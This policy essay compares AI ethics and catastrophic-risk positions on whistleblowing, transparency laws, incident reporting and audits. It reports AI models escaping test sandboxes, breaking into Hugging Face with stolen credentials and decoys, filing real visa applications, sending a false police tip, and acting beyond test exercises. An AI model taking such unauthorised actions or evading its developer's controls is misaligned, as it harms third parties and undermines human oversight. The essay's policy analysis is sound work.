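Soon afterward OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Two days earlier its president had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. Another, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive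 information, and they reply that they stayed within the mandates of their jobs.

Koch runs a group that helps AI whistleblowers, and the article argues for outside regulation, so it doesn't settle who is right. But even if the researchers' account is accurate, existing proposals might not have helped them. A private evaluator is not a government authority or a superior, and neither law lists talking to one as a protected disclosure. The evaluators themselves might not be protected either, because they work for neither the AI company nor the government.

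### Where the camps part

The federal bill would give catastrophic-risk advocates most of what they need, since a model that could help kill thousands of people is a substantial danger to public safety. Ethics advocates would gain protection for reports of illegal discrimination, and of wage theft that breaks federal law during AI development. They would gain little protection for reports of legal harms that threaten fairness or privacy rather than safety. Gebru's paper would probably still fall outside the bill. Protecting reports of violations of state AI laws would help, because states have gone further than Congress in regulating algorithmic discrimination.

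The camps also focus on different people whom the laws leave out. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom work at a center devoted to controlling advanced AI, want to protect outside evaluators by extending the federal bill to people with access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement. Ethics advocates worry more about data workers, who label training material and screen violent content, often for subcontractors in poorer countries. The bill would protect an American data worker from the subcontractor that pays her, but it probably wouldn't stop the AI company from dropping the subcontractor. A worker in another country might have no protection.

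Both camps have reasons to want a route to the press. The Right to Warn signatories asked for one as a last resort, and Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when official channels fail or would be futile, or when danger is imminent. Those conditions suit an engineer who fears an attack better than a researcher who has found a legal form of bias. There may be no agency with the power to act on the researcher's report, and publicity is her main hope. Catastrophic-risk advocates, however, have good reason to keep instructions for building a weapon out of any public warning.

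The dispute over trade secrets divides the camps less neatly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended narrowing the group of protected workers, arguing that too many people might use the protection unfairly against companies. Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network regretted the change, as did catastrophic-risk researchers. Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government office that would receive confidential reports and keep companies' secrets from competitors. That could work well for reports about a dangerous model, but it would be less useful to an ethics researcher who objects that the company keeps the source of its training data secret from the public.

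## What should AI developers have to publish, and about which harms?

Helen Toner, who helped write the 2024 list of common ground, called more transparency from frontier developers one of the AI policy ideas "with the most consensus behind it", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. But AI ethics advocates mostly want developers to disclose what goes into a model and whom it hurts, while catastrophic-risk advocates want them to disclose how they test for severe dangers and control them. California has partly met both requests, with AB 2013 covering training data and SB 53 covering catastrophic risk. Neither law makes a developer publish what it knows about its models' everyday harms.

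### The model, the company and the effects

Ethics researchers wrote the standard templates for disclosing facts about a model. In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which the people who assemble a dataset record where the data came from, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. Mitchell, Gebru and others then proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses, known limits and test results broken down by characteristics such as race and sex. An analysis of 32,111 model cards, cited in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), found that developers fill them in unevenly. In their 2023 reply to the pause letter, the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers asked for laws requiring developers to document and disclose training data and model architectures.

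Catastrophic-risk advocates have focused on disclosure about the company, above all its safety framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later, but only twelve had done so by December 2025.

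A newer demand is for disclosure about models that a company uses internally, often to speed up its own AI research, before outsiders know much about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers reveal what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them.

Developers who disclosed a system's effects would tell the public who uses it, for what, and who gets hurt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* listed "downstream impacts" among the areas where information was lacking, along with data acquisition, safety practices and pre-release testing. SB 53 addressed safety practices and testing but barely addressed downstream impacts.

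### What SB 53 makes a developer publish

A large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

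The second document is a report published with each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

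The July 2025 draft would have required developers to disclose more than the final law does. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to report how much access outside testers got before release and how the company limited the testers' freedom to speak. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to publish its reasons for releasing it. Readers of the reports the final law requires may learn that an outside group tested a model but not how long the group had.

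Companies may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

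Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers everything a company says on the subject, including in interviews and advertisements, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

SB 53 lets a developer publish the required information in a model card, a format that came from the ethics camp, but it requires little of the information the format was designed to report. If a new model gave useful help with a pathogen and also gave women worse medical advice than men, the developer would have to summarize its assessment of the pathogen risk but could leave out the difference in medical advice.

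New York's RAISE Act copies most of these duties. It also creates an office that can write further publication rules, so New York could require more detail without passing another law, whereas California would have to amend SB 53.

### Training data under AB 2013

AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to what ethics advocates had asked for. It applies to generative AI generally, with no threshold for deaths or damage. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces such laws partly to academics who campaigned for the equivalent of nutrition labels on AI.

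A developer must post a high-level summary of its training data. The summary covers the sources and amount of data, when the developer collected it, whether it bought or licensed any, how it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The developer must also disclose whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work.

Shen and colleagues argue that these facts are often too general to achieve the law's apparent aims. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book would learn that the training data contains copyrighted works, which she had probably assumed. She needs to know whether the data includes her own book, but AB 2013 does not require the company to say. She can't find out by testing the chatbot either, because a model can memorize a passage without reproducing it when asked.

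Checking the summaries is just as hard. Nobody can tell from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data or whether the workers who labeled it were paid what the company reports. Shen and colleagues expect that some checks will depend on complaints from data workers and vendors. Data workers have little whistleblower protection, especially if they live abroad, so this part of the ethics agenda depends on extending that protection to them.

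Even a perfect data summary would not show a rejected job applicant that software had scored her application, so she needs notice from the employer. Several states have set consent or governance rules for automated decisions with legal consequences, beginning with California in 2018, but California's broader bill, AB 1018, stalled in 2025.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best measure of what companies publish voluntarily is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition came out in December 2025. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions: 34 about the resources behind a model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed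 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last at 14. Companies did best on safeguards for customers who build on their models, earning 75% of the available points, and on release practices and rules for acceptable use, at 69% each. They did worst on the properties of their training data (15%), usage (25%), computing power (26%) and impact (29%). Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact.

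Those are mostly facts that ethics advocates want, but catastrophic-risk advocates would not be satisfied either. Companies earned only 32% of the points for disclosures about risk. Only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose so little partly because of lawsuits, since describing their data or risks may help copyright owners or injured customers sue them.

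The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and part of the steep drop in 2025 comes from the researchers' changes to the test. They wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged, and stopped giving credit for vague answers. Much of the rise in 2024 also came from a change of method, because that year the researchers began asking companies to submit reports containing new information.

Still, there are signs of a real decline in transparency. AI21 Labs disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

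SB 53 should improve some of the risk scores in the next edition, but it won't affect scores on the 20 questions about training data or the nine about computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind their models, so SB 53 lets some of the most secretive companies keep withholding that information.

### What readers found in 2026

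Zhu studied how twelve developers revise their safety frameworks, using every public version that could be found. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared each material change with the company's own account of it. Suppose a company drops a promise to retest its models every six months. The change counts as announced if the company says it has loosened its testing schedule, partly announced if it says only that it has revised its testing section, and silent if it says nothing.

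Companies failed to clearly announce 64% of the changes, and they didn't mention 30% at all. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

The exact figures deserve some caution. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When a revision made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker, which raises the three-quarters figure. Many of the revisions also predate SB 53, so the study doesn't measure compliance with the law. But it does expose a gap in the law, which requires a company to justify a material change but not to list what changed. A company could therefore publish a sincere explanation that leaves out half the changes.

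Anthropic's record shows both good and bad practice. The company has published marked-up copies of its Responsible Scaling Policy showing every edit since version 2.2. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording on revisions closely follows SB 53, includes an itemized list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Anthropic withdrew the three earlier versions from its portal, so readers can't check the list against them.

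A dispute over OpenAI tested whether a developer can be held to the framework it publishes. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project said that this level required special safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

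The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its framework only because OpenAI had published it. But a company that can explain what its rule means on the day it releases a model has a great deal of control over whether the release counts as breaking that rule.

### Does publication without a standard change anything?

SB 53 does not require models to meet any particular level of safety. The Assembly committee wrote in July 2025 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and the final law doesn't either. A company could comply by setting a very high threshold for danger, promising a few easy tests and running them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for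 Responsible Innovation, criticized the law by quoting the California working group whose advice had inspired it: "Transparency alone is insufficient".

The law may even reward vagueness, since a large developer can be fined for breaking its promises and a vague promise is hard to break. The duties also differed little from what companies already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

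Wiener replies that SB 53 makes voluntary commitments enforceable. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) offer another defense in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know which standard to impose, but that waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure, they say, would produce the evidence for better rules later. Some of the writers have a stake in the approach, including Cuéllar, who co-led the working group that recommended it and has since joined Anthropic. But the writers call SB 53 a first step and want California to build up independent evaluation too.

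Wiener's argument is sound if the commitments are clear and stay in place, but evidence from 2026 gives reason to doubt both. A company can lower its own standard without permission as long as it gives a justification. Zhu proposes making companies list every change, which would take little work, since Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of one framework. Both camps could support that without giving anything up. The argument about evidence is stronger, but it depends on lawmakers using it.

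Large developers could probably handle stricter duties. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, that California's SB 53 should go further. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### Silence about everyday harm

A developer can comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about discrimination, privacy or working conditions. The law's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk, so a false claim that a model treats all job applicants equally would be illegal only if it broke another law. The narrow scope can also frustrate catastrophic-risk advocates. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

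One defense is that no single law has to cover every harm. The California working group deliberately left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centers, and suggested that others take them up. That defense would be good if other laws covered the remaining harms, but AB 2013, for example, makes companies describe their training data without making them report whether a model trained on it is biased.

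Developers can also defend publishing little about everyday harm on practical grounds, because such harm often depends on the business that uses a model, and the developer may know little about that use. IBM and Writer, two of the most transparent companies in the index, said they lacked information about how much their customers used their models and for what. This is a fair reason not to demand complete figures on effects, but it does little to justify publishing nothing. Anthropic published an analysis of a million conversations with its own chatbot, and a developer can test a model for bias before it has any customers, as the inventors of model cards intended.

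The criticism is therefore a good reason to add requirements to SB 53 but a weak reason to oppose it. The table shows what the two California laws leave out.

| Information | Who presses for it most | SB 53 | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ethics advocates | Not required | Public summary |
| Test results | Both, for different tests | Public summary, catastrophic risks only | Not required |
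| Safety framework | Catastrophic-risk advocates | Public | Not required |
| Internal use of models | Catastrophic-risk advocates | Confidential summary of catastrophic risks | Not required |
| Users and everyday harms | Ethics advocates | Not required | Not required |

### Where the camps part

AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates could most easily agree on requiring developers to publish test results. A model card with one section on weapons and another on bias would serve both groups, and a company that already tests for both harms would spend little more to publish the results.

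Disclosure of training data is harder to secure. Ethics advocates want to know whose work and personal information a company took and how it treated the people who labeled the data. Companies have strong legal and commercial reasons to resist. Catastrophic-risk advocates would gain less from this disclosure, so they may be tempted to drop the demand if it endangers a bill on safety frameworks.

They also differ on who needs to see the information. A confidential report to a capable government office could satisfy someone who fears that a company will lose control of a model it uses internally, and publishing every detail might help a thief or an attacker. But a novelist looking for her book in the training data, or a patient who wants to know whether a chatbot gives people like her worse advice, can act on the information only if the company makes it public.

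## Which AI incidents should developers have to report, and to whom?

Incident reports show what went wrong despite the pre-release checks described in a developer's safety framework and model reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report a few kinds of severe event confidentially to a state office. Most of the harms that ethics advocates study don't qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't either, although catastrophic-risk advocates had warned for years that AI systems might escape their developers' control. The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of incident, including breaches of fundamental rights.

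### How pilots and drug makers report

American airlines must report every accident and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates but cannot punish anyone, and its conclusions can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. NASA has run a separate, voluntary system for lesser mistakes since 1976, and it is a good recipient because it has no power over pilots. A pilot who strays into another plane's path can report the mistake to NASA, which removes names before sharing the report. If the pilot reports within ten days and the mistake was honest, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine the pilot or suspend the license.

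Drug makers must report serious, unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning about them, and patients and doctors may report too. One heart attack after a new pill proves little, since people have heart attacks anyway, but fifty similar reports may justify a study. The FDA publishes much of this data, so outside researchers can also look for patterns. But they can't calculate how common a side effect is from these reports, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

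Lawmakers face the same choices with AI. A mandatory rule reaches companies that would rather keep quiet, but its definition of an incident has to be precise enough to enforce, and lawyers can argue that an awkward event falls just outside it. A voluntary system can collect vaguer worries, though only from people willing to share them. Publishing reports lets outsiders find what officials miss, but companies can admit what they did more easily if the reports are confidential. Including near misses means reading many more reports, most of which will lead to nothing useful. A company understands its own system best, but it has obvious reasons to end an investigation early.

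### Counting incidents from the news

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public record of AI failures, doesn't depend on reports from developers. Since 2020, it has recorded alleged events in which an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a news article or other public account, and editors group accounts of the same event. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, and the total passed 1,000 in 2025.

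Those numbers are a poor measure of how much harm AI does. Reporters have written much more about AI since ChatGPT came out, so the count could rise even if systems were failing no more often. Strange failures by famous companies get plenty of coverage, especially in English. But if hiring software rejects a woman because of her age, she probably never finds out, so there is no news story to add to the database. A model's near-escape from a company's test environment also goes unrecorded unless someone discloses it.

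The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, uses software to find and sort AI incidents in the news. It separates incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Violations of human rights and labor rights count as harm. The totals from the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database are not comparable because the two select and group articles differently.

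Automatic sorting can also apply a category too broadly. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is very important to programmers, but few people would class a website that hosts AI models with a power grid. Someone using the monitor to count attacks on infrastructure would need to read the entries.

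### What California and New York require

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the enacted text that AGORA reproduces:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, with the law's usual threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
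- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last can apply before any harm to people or property, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behavior.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state can be short, but it must give the date, explain why the event qualifies as a reportable incident, describe it in plain words and note whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require an independent investigation or an account of the cause.

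These reports are exempt from public records requests. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an anonymized summary each year. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists how to triage incident information as one of California's early choices.

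New York's definition of an incident closely follows California's, but its deadline is 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could delay its report by putting off that determination. Reports go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services and are also confidential. The first yearly summary is due in 2028.

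A short deadline helps only once the company has noticed the problem. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026). The police complained of a roughly two-month delay, but nearly all of that time had passed before either state's reporting period would have begun.

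### The break-ins during testing

OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks turned off. The only way out was through an internal service that fetched software packages from public repositories, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in with the help of stolen credentials.

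Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. OpenAI's agents had turned Artifactory, the tool that stored the software packages, into an improvised message board before they used it to get online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The message board is a good argument for reporting near misses, since it hurt nobody and no state law would have required a report about it. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

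The break-in didn't have to be reported either. Pho reported that California officials said it fell below SB 53's threshold, and *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reached the same conclusion about the laws of New York and Illinois. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. The closest fit is the deception category, because the attack on Hugging Face included decoy activity. But the decoys seem to have targeted Hugging Face, and the law requires both deception of the developer and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

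SB 53's exclusion for safety tests applies only to the deception category, and only when the test is designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of test is too broad. If the escaped models had injured someone, OpenAI would have had to report it even if it happened during a test.

The July 2025 draft might have covered the break-in. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a loss of control also counted under that draft if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", and deception of the developer counted even if it did not increase catastrophic risk. When lawmakers narrowed the bill, they removed the wording most likely to have covered the first big case of the kind that catastrophic-risk advocates feared.

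### Wider definitions after the break-ins

In October 2026 the federal standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary guidance for developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. An event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident is a near miss. If an agent misbehaves because of a hacker's hidden instructions, the guidance treats those instructions, rather than a loss of control, as the main cause.

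One of Anthropic's cases fits this definition well. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode to the government, though SB 53 wouldn't have required it to.

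Hoefer also reports that the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process. But the agencies' guidance remains voluntary, so it doesn't require companies to report near misses.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from GovAI, a research group that studies the governance of advanced AI, recommends writing more of this into law. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The paper also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which records developers must preserve, and checks that they have fixed the failure. In November, California's own review called for broader incident reporting. It did so after dozens of escapes from test environments, according to the Governor of California's *Governor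 Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to act for that recommendation to take effect.

### Europe's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act has no threshold of 50 casualties. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
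- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights

The last item matters most to ethics advocates, because it can cover discrimination or a loss of privacy that causes no physical injury. The regulator that receives such a report must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

The act normally gives providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or police identification, 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. They have two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or involves a widespread breach of rights. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission sought to delay most high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents without undue delay.

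The table applies these rules to three events. The EU column assumes that each happened in Europe, and the third entry also assumes that the high-risk rules are in force.

| Event | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| During a test, a model breaks into a real company's systems | No. Nobody is hurt and the damage is not catastrophic | Possibly, if the break-in seriously harms property |
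| A teenager dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | Probably not. One death is no catastrophe, and the developer may not have lost control | Probably, if the chatbot contributed to the death and runs on one of the most powerful models |
| Police arrest the wrong person after a false facial-recognition match | No. The software is not a frontier model | Probably, if the arrest breaches EU obligations that protect fundamental rights |

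The suicide is the hardest case under the American laws. SB 53 covers a single death if a loss of control caused it, but it doesn't define loss of control. A family could argue that a chatbot is out of control if it encourages self-harm against its developer's rules. The company would reply that the model was running where it was supposed to and that staff could have switched it off at any time. The company's reading is probably better, since the law elsewhere describes a model "evading" control. Several families have sued over such deaths, but their lawsuits don't count as incident reports. Starting in July 2027, California's separate companion chatbot law, SB 243, will require operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not how many users die.

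Facial-recognition software has led to wrongful arrests more than once. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after the software matched his driver's license photo to security footage of a thief. They held him for about 30 hours. Changing SB 53's casualty threshold would not make his case reportable, because the law applies only to frontier models. The EU act would require the software's provider to report the arrest, but the provider might not learn of it unless the police or Williams spoke up.

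### What developers reported in 2026

Nobody outside government can look up how many reports California received in 2026, and New York's duty to report doesn't begin until January 2027. California's first summary will be of limited use even to lawmakers, because if it lists no incidents, they won't know whether nothing serious happened or developers read the definition narrowly.

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from sources other than mandatory reports. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also told the press it had been in touch with law enforcement. Anthropic reported its models' unintended actions to the US government. GovAI credits the discovery of recent incidents to independent research and to disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents hacked and government evaluators, but not to any mandatory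 report. This is fairly strong evidence that the reporting laws are missing important events, since many of these disclosures depended on a company choosing to speak or a victim noticing the attack.

Candid incident reports can expose a company to legal action. California's attorney general investigated OpenAI after the break-in and sued in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A company's lawyers could easily conclude that the next report should say less about early warnings. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbor arrangements to encourage early, honest reports. Aviation offers a narrow model for this. A pilot who reports an honest mistake to NASA avoids a penalty, but passengers injured in a crash can still sue the airline.

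### Where the camps part

Catastrophic-risk advocates can get most of what they want by extending SB 53 to near misses and to incidents in which a model escapes control without hurting anyone. That extension would not cover cases like that of Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Ethics advocates need reports about ordinary software that harms people one at a time, and about patterns that appear only when someone compares many cases. For example, an investigator who compared a thousand rejected job applications could find that a hiring system turns away older women, which a single rejection would be unlikely to reveal.

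Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, come closest to joining the two demands. Writing for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, they argue that New York should judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, instead of by computing power. They want reports from the whole chain of companies that build and deploy AI, because a developer that releases its model for download can't see what happens to it afterward. Their approach could cover both a computer worm that runs on a small model and an error in a hospital. It would also produce far more reports, perhaps too many for a small state office to read closely.

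The camps also differ over who should read the reports, as they do with other disclosures. A regulator can act on a report of how a model escaped without making it public, but a civil-rights lawyer who wants to know whether a face-matching system has failed before needs a public record that names the product. The anonymous totals that California plans to compile won't help her. The FDA publishes side-effect reports that name the drug but not the patient. An AI register could likewise name the product but not the person harmed in reports of everyday harms, while keeping the technical details of an escape confidential.

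People affected by AI can file a report in California and New York, but only about a critical safety incident. California asks them to explain why the event qualifies, which a grieving parent or a hacked company may have no way of knowing. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Catastrophic-risk advocates also have some reason to want stronger public reporting, since Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI understood what its own models had done. But a channel for hacked companies and outside experts could satisfy them, while ethics advocates want one for people who lost a job or spent a night in jail and may not know that software was involved until someone else's report reveals it.

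## Do both camps want the same kind of independent audit?

Both camps want outsiders to check developers' work, because developers write their own safety frameworks and are the first to decide whether an event counts as a reportable incident. But the camps want different checks. AI ethics advocates mostly want audits that measure whether a system already in use discriminates. Catastrophic-risk advocates want tests of what a new model could do if it were misused or escaped human control, and audits of whether a company keeps its safety promises. From 2028, Illinois will require audits only of whether companies keep their safety promises. The camps agree more about the auditor, who they think should be free of the company's influence and have access to more information than the public does.

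### Three jobs called auditing

A **bias audit** compares a system's results for different groups of people. New York City has required such audits of hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. To calculate it, the auditor needs records of the tool's decisions and of the applicants' sex and race, but not the tool's code.

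A **capability test** measures what a model can do if someone asks it to do harm, or if it goes beyond what anyone asked. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Testers judge the model on tasks with checkable answers, and they need a version of it that ordinary customers can't get.

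A **compliance audit** compares a company's conduct with a written standard, such as a law or the company's own safety framework. The auditor needs to see internal documents and question staff. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that Europe's Digital Services Act already requires such audits of very large online platforms. For safety frameworks, the nearest American example is the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which relied only on published documents. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have determined whether the complaint was correct.

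| | Bias audit | Capability test | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | A product in use, often at one employer | A model, often before release | A company |
| Criteria | Differences in results between groups | Success at dangerous tasks | The company's framework or the law |
| Access needed | Decision records with people's sex and race | The model without safeguards, ideally its internals too | Unredacted documents and staff |
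| Example | New York City hiring tools | UK test of Claude Mythos 5 | Illinois, from 2028 |

A good result in one column is no evidence about the others. An employer could use a model to reject qualified women even if the company that sells it fully follows its framework and the model can't help anyone build a weapon.

### Who counts as independent

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. A company's own staff do first-party audits, and contractors do second-party audits. Third-party auditors, typically journalists, academics or civil-rights groups, have no contract with the company.

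By that definition, the "third-party" auditors in Illinois's law will be second-party auditors, because the developer hires and pays them. The auditors whom employers hire under Local Law 144 are also second-party auditors. Two groups can therefore sign the same call for third-party audits when one means an accounting firm with technical staff and the other means a newspaper.

Who hires the auditor matters because the client may also control which questions the auditor asks and who sees the findings. Two companies that sell software for screening job candidates, HireVue and pymetrics, both hired outside auditors. HireVue showed the final report only to people who signed a nondisclosure agreement, and critics said the company had misrepresented the results. The auditors of pymetrics examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and findings. But pymetrics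 had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors, so researchers objected in an open letter when the company marketed the study as a third-party audit.

ProPublica's journalists had no such ties to Northpointe, the company that sold the criminal risk score they tested. They found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants. ProPublica chose what to test and published the results, which Northpointe could not block.

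*Outsider Oversight* (2022) finds clear precedent in older industries for auditors compromised because the company they examine selects, pays or employs them, and for others who struggle to get access. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) concludes that audits by researchers and civil society are vital even where the law already requires companies to commission their own. Neither kind of audit is enough on its own, because auditors a company commissions may be compromised, and a company has little reason to give access to auditors it can't control.

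### What the auditor gets to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what auditors can do with each level of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer does. If a model refuses a thousand requests for help with a pathogen, the auditor still doesn't know whether a differently worded request would succeed.

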